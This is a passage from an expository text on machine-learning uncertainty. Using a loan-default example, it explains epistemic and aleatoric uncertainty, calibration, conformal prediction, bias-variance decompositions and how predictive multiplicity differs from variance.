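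The example in the proof can be restated in terms of loans. A lender has lent only to salaried people, half of whom default, and now a self-employed person applies. Suppose that self-employed borrowers either all default or all repay, with equal probability, and that the salaried loans give no information about which. The mutual information is 1 bit, so by the usual measure all the uncertainty about this applicant is epistemic. A million more salaried loans would not reduce it, but the outcome of one loan to a self-employed person would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from a different source can remove.

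Disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that when an ensemble is trained with methods that use many datasets at once, its members can converge on the same prediction while the epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In the loan example, they would all give the self-employed applicant a score of 0.5, and the formula would attribute all the uncertainty to noise, as in the right column of the table.

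Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In Alamri and colleagues' summary, they argue that the split is always relative to a stated setup, which fixes whether the modeller may add data, features or a richer hypothesis class. The same uncertainty may be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. They also argue that critics have found flaws in particular formulas, not in the distinction. This answers the charge of incoherence only for researchers who state their setup, and Bickford Smith and colleagues complained that many don't.

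Alamri and colleagues take a position in between and ask which resource would reduce a given uncertainty. In one experiment with known true probabilities, the boundary between the two classes was curved. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, remained too uncertain however much data it had. This excess uncertainty would count as noise if noise were defined as whatever more data can't remove, but a sufficiently wide neural network removed it. More data can also increase uncertainty. A flexible network was overconfident when it had few records, and more data made it less certain while bringing it closer to the truth.

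The two parts are also hard to estimate separately in practice, and a better definition would not fix that by itself. Kirchhof and colleagues report tests by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that estimate both parts. For every method, the two estimates ranked cases in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) cite several studies in which the noise estimate detected inputs unlike the training data better than the epistemic estimate did, even though the epistemic estimate is meant for this. They propose adding uncertainty about the domain as a third source.

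Other researchers have tried to define the purpose of the estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) argues that no measure is best for every task and that the choice should depend on the application, which is close to the loss-based view. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) treats mutual information and the variance of the scores as estimates of *regret*, the extra error a model makes compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor. It proposes judging such measures by how well they identify regret. An ensemble can miss some of this regret because its members may share a statistical bias.

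### Calibration and prediction sets

All of these measures are calculated from the models' own scores. If 100 models each give an applicant a risk of 0.02, every formula above gives almost no uncertainty, even if all 100 are wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on checking models against real outcomes.

One such check is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives a score of s, the share who default is s. A model can pass this check without being informative. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening is calibrated, and so is one who always announces 0% or 100% and is always right.

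Two calibrated models can also disagree about many people. Suppose 400 borrowers fall into four equal groups. Model A uses only their debts, and model B uses only how long they have held their jobs.

| Debt | Time in job | People | Defaults | Score from A | Score from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | short | 100 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| high | long | 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| low | short | 100 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
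| low | long | 100 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A gives 200 people a score of 0.6, and 120 of them (60%) default. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.4, and 80 of them (40%) default. The same is true of B, so both models are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, each is wrong about 160 people. Yet they give opposite predictions for the 200 people in the two middle rows, who are half of the borrowers. Calibration compares one model's scores with the outcomes, so A's calibration can't show whether B exists.

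Dawid limits this disagreement with a stricter check, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group that one could pick out using the forecaster's information. Model A passes if the information is debt alone. It fails if the information includes time in the job, because it gives 0.6 to the people in the second row, of whom only 50% default. Dawid proves that two forecasters who use the same information and both pass must agree in the long run. The result doesn't determine any single person's risk, since one could change the forecasts for a few people and still pass. No general method guarantees forecasts that will pass.

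*Conformal prediction* instead gives each person a set of possible outcomes. A lender that wants these sets to contain the true outcome 90% of the time could proceed as follows.

1. It trains a model and holds back 999 other loans.
2. For each of these loans, it computes a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. It sorts the 999 values and takes the 900th smallest as a cut-off. Suppose this is 0.72.
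4. For a new applicant, it includes every outcome whose strangeness would be at most 0.72.

An applicant with a score of 0.56 has a strangeness of 0.44 for default and 0.56 for repayment, so her set contains both outcomes and her case is left undecided. For an applicant with a score of 0.8, the values are 0.2 and 0.8, so the set contains only default. The method works because the strangeness of a new applicant's actual outcome is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, provided she comes from the same population as the 999 borrowers. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model tends to produce larger sets.

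The guarantee is an average over people, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call marginal coverage. If the sets are right for 95% of 800 applicants and 70% of another 200, they are right for 90% overall. A patient or a borrower would rather have *conditional* coverage, a 90% chance that the set is right for people with her features, but the procedure above doesn't provide it.

The guarantee also does not rule out a conflict with another model. A rival lender could follow the same four steps with an equally accurate model and give an applicant the set {repayment}, while the first lender gives her {default}. Because one of the two sets must be wrong, such conflicts can affect at most 20% of people if each lender's sets miss the outcome for 10%. Both lenders could still truthfully claim 90% coverage, and neither would discover a conflict from its own records.

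## The bias-variance decomposition: error averaged over training runs

Calibration and prediction sets compare one finished model with real outcomes. The bias-variance decomposition describes the training procedure. It splits the average error of all the models the procedure could have produced into noise, statistical bias and variance.

### The derivation for squared loss

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) contains the derivation that later researchers usually cite. It starts with one applicant, whose features x are fixed. Her outcome y is 1 if she defaults, which has probability p, and 0 if she repays. A training run produces a model that gives her a risk score s, and the loss is the squared difference (y − s)². A score of 0.56 gives a loss of about 0.19 if she defaults and 0.31 if she repays.

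The outcome y varies among people with the same features, and the score s varies with the training sample and the seed. E stands for the average over both. Let s̄ now be the average score over all possible training runs with a fixed sample size, say 8,000 loans.

1. Write the error as y − s = (y − p) + (p − s). Its square is (y − p)² + (p − s)² + 2(y − p)(p − s).
2. Take the average. Among people with features x, y − p averages zero. The applicant is new, so her outcome is independent of the loans that the lender trained on, and the product term also averages zero. This leaves E[(y − p)²] + E[(p − s)²].
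3. Write the remaining gap as p − s = (p − s̄) + (s̄ − s) and square it in the same way. Here p − s̄ is a fixed number and s̄ − s averages zero over the training runs, so the product term vanishes again.

Since E[(y − p)²] is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), the result is

E[(y − s)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − s̄)² + E[(s − s̄)²]

or expected error = noise + squared bias + variance. Noise is an average over the outcomes of people with the same features, and variance is an average over training runs. Statistical bias is the gap between two averages, the typical score and the true default rate. To describe a whole population, one averages each term over everybody's features.

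Suppose the applicant's p is 0.55, and that half of all training runs give her a score of 0.3 and the other half give her 0.5. Then s̄ is 0.4, the noise is 0.2475, the squared bias is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the variance is 0.01. These three terms add up to 0.28.

The lender, however, deploys one model. If that model gives her a score of 0.5, its expected error for her is 0.2475 + 0.05² = 0.25. If it gives her 0.3, the error is 0.31. Neither equals the procedure's average of 0.28. Geman and colleagues point out that one training set may yield an excellent model even when the procedure is unreliable. A single model's score can be close to p or far from it, but it has no variance, because variance is defined across training runs.

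### The trade-off between bias and variance

Geman and colleagues illustrate the two terms with a method that scores a case by averaging the outcomes of the k most similar past cases. Suppose the past borrower most similar to the applicant also had a 55% chance of default, the 25 most similar each had a 50% chance, and 20% of all 8,000 borrowers defaulted.

| Past borrowers averaged (k) | Average score s̄ | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error, with noise of 0.2475 |
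| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.495 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.1225 | 0.00002 | 0.37 |

With k = 1, the score is right on average, but it is always 0 or 1, depending on what a single past borrower did. With k = 8,000, the score hardly changes from sample to sample, but it does not depend on anything about the applicant. A value of k between these two gives the smallest error.

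From examples like this, Geman and colleagues concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) tested that claim in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* by increasing the number of units in a network's single hidden layer. For each width, they trained 50 networks on different bootstrap samples. Both bias and variance fell as the networks grew wider, even with only 100 training examples, but the trend did not hold when they made networks deeper instead. They also noted that the earlier network experiments had not shown the predicted rise in variance, and that Geman and colleagues had attributed its absence to training that had not converged.

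The decomposition holds either way, because it is an algebraic identity. The trade-off is a tendency of some methods, such as averaging similar cases.

The terms are hard to measure on real data because nobody knows p. Neal and colleagues followed standard practice and used each recorded outcome in place of p, which amounts to assuming that there is no noise. Any noise is then counted as bias. For the applicant above, the average of (y − s̄)² is 0.2475 + 0.0225 = 0.27, twelve times her true squared bias.

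### Why yes-or-no predictions are harder

The variance of a score is a poor guide to how often the lender's decision changes between training runs. If half the runs score an applicant at 0.6 and half at 0.9, the variance is 0.0225, but every run rejects her at a threshold of 0.5. The earlier scores of 0.49 and 0.51 have a variance of only 0.0001, but they fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the decision changes. The error rate is still at most four times the squared error, because a wrong decision at that threshold means the score was at least 0.5 away from the outcome.

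One way to decompose the error rate itself is to treat the predictions as the numbers 0 and 1. The squared difference between outcome and prediction is then 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the derivation still works. If q is the share of training runs that predict 1 for a person,

error rate = p(1 − p) + (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, proposed a decomposition of this kind, partly because an earlier one by Kong and Dietterich could give a negative variance. Under Kohavi and Wolpert's decomposition, even the Bayes-optimal predictor can count as biased, because a yes-or-no prediction can never equal a probability such as 0.55. For an applicant with p = 0.55, that predictor always predicts default, so q = 1 and the squared bias is 0.45² = 0.2025.

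Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, listed this among the faults of earlier proposals and offered definitions that work for squared loss and for mistakes alike. For yes-or-no predictions, they are:

- The *main prediction* is the one that most training runs make.
- Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal one, and 0 if they agree.
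- Variance is the chance that a training run departs from the main prediction.
- Noise is the chance that the outcome differs from the Bayes-optimal prediction.

For people whose main prediction is right, variance adds to the error. For people whose main prediction is wrong, variance reduces it.

The table compares two procedures for a person whose right answer is certainly 1, so there is no noise. Models from the first procedure predict 0 with probability 0.6, and models from the second do so with probability 0.9.

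| | Models say 0 with chance 0.6 | Models say 0 with chance 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Domingos: bias | 1 | 1 |
| Domingos: variance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Domingos: bias − variance | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Squared version: (p − q)² | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Squared version: q(1 − q) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Squared version: sum | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Both procedures usually misclassify her. There are only two possible answers, so any model that disagrees with the wrong main prediction is right, and the less stable procedure is therefore wrong less often. The squared-error decomposition gives the same total error for each procedure but attributes the improvement to lower bias, because the average prediction is closer to 1.

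If the lender uses an ensemble that takes a majority vote over a large number of runs of the less stable procedure, the vote is almost always 0, and this person's error rate rises from 0.6 to nearly 1. For someone whose right answer is 0, the same vote lowers the error rate from 0.4 to nearly 0. Voting removes variance in both cases, but this increases error when the typical prediction is wrong.

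Unequal costs change the size of the effect. If accepting a defaulter costs the lender 4 units, as before, the less stable procedure in the table costs 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 units on average and the more stable one costs 3.6. In this example, the average cost falls by 0.04 units for each additional percentage point of variance. Domingos gives a version of the decomposition for such costs.

Noise also enters this decomposition differently, because it is scaled before being added to the bias and variance. If 62% of training runs predict default for the rejected applicant with p = 0.55, the bias is 0, the variance is 0.38 and the noise is 0.45. These sum to 0.83, but the error rate is 0.488, because noise makes some predictions that match the Bayes-optimal one wrong and some that differ from it right. Domingos therefore multiplies the noise by 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24, which gives 0.108 + 0.38 = 0.488.

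James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, explains why no definition satisfies everybody. Under squared loss, variance measures both how much predictions spread and how much that spread raises the error. Under other losses these two quantities differ, and James calls the first the variance and the second the *variance effect*. For the person in the table, the less stable procedure has a variance of 0.4 and a variance effect of −0.4, so the spread lowers its error. Such cases don't seem to dominate in practice. Across six datasets, James found a median correlation of about 0.81 between the variance and its effect, so procedures with unstable predictions usually had higher error as a result.

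### Variance from the data and variance from the seed

Even when researchers agree on a formula for variance, they may disagree about what varies. A score depends on the sample of past loans, D, and on the random seed, r. Neal and colleagues separate them with the law of total variance, a standard identity:

Var(s) = Var_D(E_r[s | D]) + E_D[Var_r(s | D)]

The term to the left of the plus sign measures how much the score, averaged over all seeds for each sample, differs between samples. Neal and colleagues call it the variance due to sampling. The other term measures how much the score varies with the seed for a fixed sample, averaged over the samples. They call it the variance due to optimization.

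They estimated both terms by training 100 networks at each width, using ten seeds on each of ten training samples. Once the networks had more weights than they needed to fit the training data, the variance due to optimization fell with width, while the variance due to sampling rose slowly and levelled off. In wide networks, the remaining variance therefore came mostly from the training sample rather than the seed.

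The labels are less clear-cut than they look. Suppose there are only two possible samples and two seeds, all equally likely, and that they give an applicant these scores:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sample B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The total variance is 0.03. The averages for the two samples are 0.6 and 0.4, which have a variance of 0.01, so the formula above assigns 0.01 to sampling and the remaining 0.02 to optimization. It is equally valid to average over samples for each seed first. The seeds' averages are also 0.6 and 0.4, so this order assigns 0.01 to optimization and 0.02 to sampling.

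*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) removes the ambiguity by adding a third part, the *interaction*, which is the variance that data and seed explain together beyond what each explains alone. In the table, the data, the seed and the interaction each account for 0.01. The interaction is nonzero because the seed makes a difference on sample A but not on sample B.

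They applied this to *double descent*, in which test error peaks when a model has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows. In a simplified type of network that they could analyse mathematically, the interaction caused the peak. Splitting the variance in Neal and colleagues' order would have attributed the peak to the seed, and the reverse order would have attributed it to the data. Averaging models over either many seeds or many samples removed the peak, because both kinds of averaging shrink the interaction.

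Some researchers go further and leave the seed out of the variance altogether. Adlam and Pennington describe a convention that computes the bias for each seed and then averages the results. Suppose the applicant in the table has p = 0.5. Her average score over all four runs equals p, so the bias is zero and the variance is 0.03. But for each seed, her average score misses p by 0.1. The convention therefore reports a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02, which means it counts part of the seed's effect as bias. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) defines two variances, one over datasets and one over initial weights, and gives each its own bias.

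The choice matters to a lender that has only one file of past loans. If the lender holds sample B and trains with both seeds, it gets 0.4 twice and might conclude that its procedure is stable, although another sample would often have given a different score. If it holds sample A, it gets 0.8 and 0.4, which makes the procedure look less stable than it is overall.

### How the terms match aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

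*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) connects the decomposition to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Noise corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, and no choice of model affects it. Variance corresponds to *estimation uncertainty*, which comes from learning from limited data. Bias corresponds to *model uncertainty*, which comes from using a model that can't match the true relationship. Squared bias and variance together make up the epistemic part and equal E[(p − s)²], the average squared distance between the score and p.

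The correspondence depends on the features, because the amount of noise depends on them. In the earlier example, news of layoffs cut the noise among 1,000 borrowers from 0.21 to 0.09. Gruber and colleagues show that this 0.12 reduction, which is noise to a lender without the news, equals the average squared bias of the old prediction to a lender who has it. The old prediction of 0.3 was too low by 0.6 for a quarter of the borrowers and too high by 0.2 for the rest, so its average squared bias was 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12.

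Missing features can also hide whose outcomes are noisiest. Suppose that 125 of the 250 people facing layoffs defaulted, as did 175 of the other 750. The variance of the outcome would be 0.25 among those facing layoffs, but a lender who didn't know about the layoffs would assume 0.21 for everybody.

For this reason, Gruber and colleagues argue that model uncertainty can still matter when developers use neural networks, even though these can approximate almost any function. The common view that it stops mattering assumes that the data contain all the relevant features, measured without error.

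### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Most estimates of epistemic uncertainty use the spread of scores across a set of models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that this spread omits bias entirely. The spread measures how far the models are from one another, whereas bias is how far their average is from the truth, which can't be determined from the models alone.

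Bias can be divided into two parts. *Approximation error* arises when even the best model in the hypothesis class falls short of the truth, and it can vanish for large neural networks. *Estimation bias* remains because developers train on limited data and use regularization (penalties or other restrictions that keep a model from fitting the training data too closely). Regularization makes it possible to learn from limited data, but it can push all the models in an ensemble in the same direction.

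Suppose 10% of a small group of borrowers default, and regularization pulls their scores towards the overall default rate of 20%. A hundred networks might then all give them a score of 0.2. Because the scores don't vary, the usual formulas give zero epistemic uncertainty and a noise estimate of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The true noise is 0.09, and the squared bias is 0.01. If 30% of the group defaulted and the networks still gave a score of 0.2, the noise estimate would still be 0.16, but the true noise would be 0.21. With yes-or-no outcomes, bias can make the noise estimate too high or too low.

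Jiménez and colleagues studied networks that predict a continuous quantity and estimate the noise from the size of their own errors, so a systematic error inflates the noise estimate. In their main experiment, the networks predicted an outcome y from one feature x on artificial data. The true curve oscillated rapidly with almost no noise at low x, and was smooth with a lot of noise at high x. They used a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data with different seeds. Regularization kept the networks from learning the curve at low x, so their predictions there were systematically wrong. The ensemble's noise estimate was too high in that region, and its epistemic estimate stayed low despite the systematic error.

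In another test on the same data, they compared an ensemble of ten networks with a reference built by drawing 20 datasets and training ten networks on each. The ensemble captured the variance from the seed but not the variance from the data, which a lender with a single file of loans would also miss. Ensembles trained on bootstrap samples still underestimated the total variance, as did every other method they tested, including several Bayesian ones.

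Artificial data with one feature are far simpler than loan records, but the researchers knew the true curve, which made the failure easier to diagnose. They report the same problems on a real dataset, where the reference is only approximate because they had to imitate new samples by splitting the existing data into separate parts. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for example on held-out data. For the group of borrowers above, held-out loans would show a 10% default rate where the models predict 20%. That check needs enough past borrowers in the group, and it can't find errors that average out within the group.

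### Statistical bias and unfairness

Geman and colleagues call a procedure biased for a person if its average prediction differs from the true average outcome among people with the same features. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a biased lender treats some people unfairly. They recommend adding bias on purpose, in the form of built-in assumptions about a problem, because they consider complex tasks essentially impossible to learn without it.

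A procedure can have no statistical bias and still be unfair. Suppose a bank once charged the residents of one district higher interest, and more of them defaulted as a result. A procedure whose average score equals their true default rate has zero statistical bias, but it will reject more of them than of otherwise similar people elsewhere. The method that averages all 8,000 past borrowers gives everybody the same score, even though it is heavily biased for most applicants.

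Statistical bias can also cause unfairness. In the example of the small group with a 10% default rate, regularization gives members a score of 0.2. If the lender rejects applicants at that score, it turns away good risks because its records include few people from their group.

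## How multiplicity differs from variance

Variance averages over every model that a training procedure could have produced, good or bad. Multiplicity covers only models whose loss is within ε of the best model's, including any that no training procedure would produce. Two examples, simple enough to calculate in full, show how much variance and multiplicity can differ.

### Predicting one number

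Suppose a lender wants to predict how many years borrowers take to repay a certain kind of loan. The average is 5 years and the variance is 4. The lender uses no features, so each model in its hypothesis class predicts the same constant c for every borrower. The lender has records of n = 100 repaid loans with an average of ȳ years and, as a crude form of regularization, predicts 0.9 × ȳ.

Over many samples of 100 loans, ȳ averages 5 and has a variance of 4/100 = 0.04. The lender's predictions therefore average 4.5 and have a variance of 0.9² × 0.04 = 0.0324. For a new borrower, the expected squared error is

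4 (noise) + 0.25 (squared bias) + 0.0324 (variance) = 4.2824.

The Rashomon set is calculated differently. On the lender's sample, the average squared error of a constant c is the variance within the sample plus (c − ȳ)². The best constant is ȳ, so with ε = 0.04 the set contains every constant with (c − ȳ)² ≤ 0.04, which is the interval ȳ ± 0.2.

| | n = 4 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
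| Variance of the lender's prediction, 0.9 × ȳ | 0.81 | 0.0324 | 0.000324 |
| Variance of the plain average, ȳ | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Width of the Rashomon set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that ȳ is within 0.2 of the true mean (normal outcomes) | 16% | 68% | almost 100% |

Going from 100 loans to 10,000 cuts the variance a hundredfold but doesn't change the width of the interval, which depends only on ε. The interval would shrink if the lender set ε based on the uncertainty in its baseline's measured performance, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues advise.

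The lender's prediction is not in the set. If ȳ is 5.1, the set runs from 4.9 to 5.3 and the lender predicts 4.59. That prediction's loss exceeds the best by 0.51² = 0.26, more than six times the tolerance. The procedure is stable, but practically none of the models it produces have a loss within the tolerance.

At n = 4, even the plain average has a large variance. Each sample's average is the best constant on that sample, so seeing which averages are really good requires the population version of the Rashomon set, which runs from 4.8 to 5.2. Only about 16% of sample averages fall inside it, so most of the models that make the variance large would not count towards multiplicity.

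The lender doesn't know that the population Rashomon set runs from 4.8 to 5.2. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) addresses this for a family of candidate models by building two sets from the data. At a chosen confidence level, the inner set contains only members of the population Rashomon set, and the outer set contains all of them. In the loan example with n = 100, a 95% confidence interval for the true mean is about ȳ ± 0.39. No constant is within 0.2 of every value in that interval, so the inner set is empty, while the outer set is ȳ ± 0.59. With 10,000 loans, the inner set is ȳ ± 0.16 and the outer set is ȳ ± 0.24. More data bring both sets closer to the population Rashomon set, whose width stays at 0.4.

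For classifiers, the set of good models can even grow as the number of records, N, increases. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes each model by which records it classifies differently, and proves that for a fixed ε the number of models in the set grows roughly as Bᴺ, where B depends on ε and the dataset. If B were 1.1, there would be about 14,000 good models for 100 records and 190 million for 200.

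### Two features that almost always match

Now suppose the outcome y always equals a yes-or-no feature A, and another feature, B, matches A for 98% of people. The hypothesis class contains two models, one that predicts y = A and one that predicts y = B. The first never errs, and the second errs on the 2% of people for whom A and B differ. With ε = 0.02, both models belong to the Rashomon set, and they disagree about those 2%.

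This example has no noise, and a procedure that always picks A has neither statistical bias nor variance. Still, for one person in fifty, some good model would have given a different classification.

A more realistic procedure would pick whichever feature makes fewer errors on the training data and toss a coin if they tie. With 50 training records, A and B match on every record in about 36% of samples (0.98⁵⁰), so the procedure picks B in about 18% of runs. With 500 records, a tie happens about once in 24,000 samples. The variance is then close to zero, but the model that uses B is still within ε of the best in the population. A lender that retrained with this procedure a thousand times would probably never find that model. The lender would have to search the hypothesis class for it, as Marx and colleagues do for linear classifiers.

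### When disagreement and variance are nearly equal

Black and colleagues prove that the two ideas are closely linked under one condition. They take a probability distribution over models, which could come from varying the seed and the data, and define two quantities, both averaged over people. The disagreement rate I is the chance that two models drawn from the distribution give a person different predictions. The variance V is the chance that one drawn model departs from the majority prediction, which is Domingos's definition. Their theorem is

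½V ≤ I ≤ 2V.

The disagreement rate is at most twice the variance V. If two models disagree about a person, at least one of them must differ from the majority prediction. The chance of that is at most V for each model, so at most 2V for the pair. The disagreement rate is also at least V/2, because a model that differs from the majority prediction disagrees with at least half of all models about that person.

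One can calculate the relationship exactly for a single person. Let v be the smaller share of models, so that v = 0.38 if 62% predict default and 38% repayment. Two independently drawn models disagree when one belongs to the smaller group and the other doesn't, which has probability

v(1 − v) + (1 − v)v = 2v(1 − v).

Since v is at most one half, 1 − v lies between one half and 1, and the disagreement rate lies between v and 2v. The theorem's lower bound can therefore rise from half the variance to the variance. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves these tighter bounds for any number of classes. It also shows that disagreement is exactly twice Kohavi and Wolpert's variance, which is q(1 − q) for yes-or-no predictions.

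| How the models split | Variance v | Disagreement 2v(1 − v) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 1.9 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 62 to 38 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.24 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The average variance over a population does not determine the average disagreement rate. If the models split 95 to 5 on every person, the average variance is 5% and the average disagreement rate is 9.5%. If they split evenly on a tenth of the population and agree on the rest, the average variance is still 5%, but the average disagreement rate drops to 5%.

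The inequality holds for any distribution over models. However, I measures multiplicity only if the distribution covers the Rashomon set, and V is the variance of a training procedure only if the distribution describes what that procedure produces. Black and colleagues meet both requirements by assuming that every model in their distribution has the same error, so that a single distribution serves as both the Rashomon set and the procedure's output. Neither example above meets both requirements. The rule that predicts 0.9 × ȳ produces models outside the set, and the procedure that always picks A produces only one of the set's two members.

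The theorem also does not cover ambiguity, the share of people whom some good model would classify differently. Black and colleagues describe a set of models in which each errs on a different person. Suppose there are 100 people, all with the outcome 1, and 100 models, each of which wrongly predicts 0 for one person. The majority prediction is right for everybody, and each model departs from it on one person, so the variance is 1% and the disagreement rate is 1.98%. Ambiguity is 100%, because whichever model the lender chooses as its baseline, some other model contradicts it on each person. Variance can therefore be low even when, for every person, some good model reverses the prediction.

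### Why more accurate models can disagree more

If there is one best predictor, one might expect better models to resemble it, and so to resemble one another. Black and colleagues prove that this is true in the limit. Let R be the error rate of the Bayes-optimal predictor and L the error rate that all the models share, and suppose that everybody's p differs from one half by more than c. Then

I ≤ (L − R) / c.

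Suppose everybody's p is either 0.2 or 0.8. The Bayes-optimal predictor is then wrong about 20% of people, and c can be arbitrarily close to 0.3. If a model's prediction for a person differs from that predictor's, its chance of error for that person is 0.8 instead of 0.2. A model with an error rate of 23% must therefore differ from the Bayes-optimal predictor on 5% of people, so two such models can disagree about at most 10%. At an error rate of 20.3%, they can disagree about at most 1%.

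The condition on p matters because either prediction is equally good for people with p = 0.5, so models can keep disagreeing about them however accurate the models become. Most models are also far from the limit. Black and colleagues argue that the accuracy of such models often improves because developers switch to more flexible ones, which have lower statistical bias and higher variance.

They illustrate this with a drawing in which a straight boundary classifies about 75% of cases correctly and a winding one 92%. Suppose the outcomes contain no noise and the simple procedure always produces the same model, which is wrong for 25% of people. Its disagreement rate is zero. Now suppose the flexible procedure's majority prediction is right for everybody, but each of its models is wrong for 8% of people. If every person has the same 8% chance of a wrong prediction, the disagreement rate is 2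 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7%. The error rate has fallen by about two thirds, but more people's predictions now depend on which model the developer happened to get.

An artificial task in Nikolaou's paper shows the opposite pattern for a method close to the best possible error rate, which was 15%. Each method trained on 4,096 cases. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error rate of 15.4%, and two forests trained on separate samples disagreed on about 1.4% of cases. A rule that copies the outcome of the single most similar past case had an error rate of 27%, and two such rules disagreed on about 30% of cases. Disagreement followed the excess error, the part above the unavoidable 15%. The total error rate would be a poor guide to disagreement, since the forests almost always agreed despite an error rate above 15%.

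Black and colleagues also state that the disagreement rate is at most 2(L − R) when the majority prediction is always Bayes-optimal. This sharper bound is wrong when outcomes are noisy. Suppose everybody resembles the rejected applicant, with p = 0.55 and a 62 to 38 split, and different models reject different people. The error rate L is 48.8% and the best possible rate R is 45%, so the bound is 7.6%, but the actual disagreement rate is 47%. The proof scales the noise by how often the majority prediction matches the Bayes-optimal one, whereas Domingos's decomposition scales it by how often individual models do.

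Agreement doesn't require accuracy at all. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that predict numbers and measure disagreement by the average squared difference between two models' predictions. For two independent runs of one procedure, this is twice the variance. They use an old identity:

disagreement = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average).

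If two models each have a squared error of 0.20 and their average has 0.19, their disagreement, measured as the mean squared difference between their predictions, is 2 × (0.40 − 0.38) = 0.04, so their predictions typically differ by about 0.2. If averaging the two models doesn't reduce the error, they must already agree, even if both are inaccurate. Two very accurate models must also nearly agree, because their disagreement can't exceed twice the sum of their errors.

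Eaton and colleagues apply this to *stacking*, in which a developer trains k models and then fits a linear regression to their predictions. They prove that the expected disagreement between two independently built stacks is at most four times the drop in error from k models to 2k, which the developer can estimate on held-out data. If 50 models give an error of 0.160 and 100 models give 0.158, two stacks of 50 have an expected disagreement of at most 0.008. Eaton and colleagues also prove related results for gradient boosting, regression trees, and neural networks when training also searches over architectures.

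But a flat error curve is not evidence of accuracy. In one of their examples, almost every available model is useless and a rare one is perfect, so small stacks agree with one another but all predict badly. The guarantee also covers only models from the same procedure. A rival lender using a different hypothesis class could still have an equally accurate model that makes different predictions.

### Which randomness counts

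Ganesh and colleagues write the difference between the two ideas as two formulas for the same person x. With D for the training data,

- variance = the variance of f(x) over different training sets D;
- predictive multiplicity = the variance of f(x) over the models in the Rashomon set for one training set D, each weighted by its probability given D.

To apply the formulas to the loan example, suppose the lender predicts the plain average ȳ, outcomes are normal with a known variance of 4, and the lender considers all values of the mean equally plausible before seeing data.

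| | n = 4 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance over training sets | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Variance within the Rashomon set, weighted by probability | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |

With four loans, the tolerance excludes most of the plausible constants, so the formula for multiplicity gives a much smaller number than the formula for variance. With 10,000 loans, every plausible constant is well inside the interval, and the two formulas agree. Multiplicity in this weighted sense shrinks as data accumulate, although the interval keeps its width. Whether more data reduce multiplicity therefore depends on whether we weight the good models by their probability.

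Ganesh and colleagues separate multiplicity from variance for another reason. They argue that the bias-variance decomposition covers only sensitivity to the dataset, while multiplicity also covers the developer's other choices. Other papers define variance more broadly. Neal and colleagues, like Adlam and Pennington, also count the effect of the random seed, and a developer who chose the features at random could count that choice as part of the procedure's randomness too. The accuracy filter and whether the training data stay fixed are differences that depend less on how variance is defined.

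Papers don't always keep these terms separate. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* uses "prediction variance" for the variance of scores within a Rashomon set, which is a measure of multiplicity. Eaton and colleagues note that other researchers use "multiplicity" for disagreement between separately trained models, without filtering those models for accuracy.

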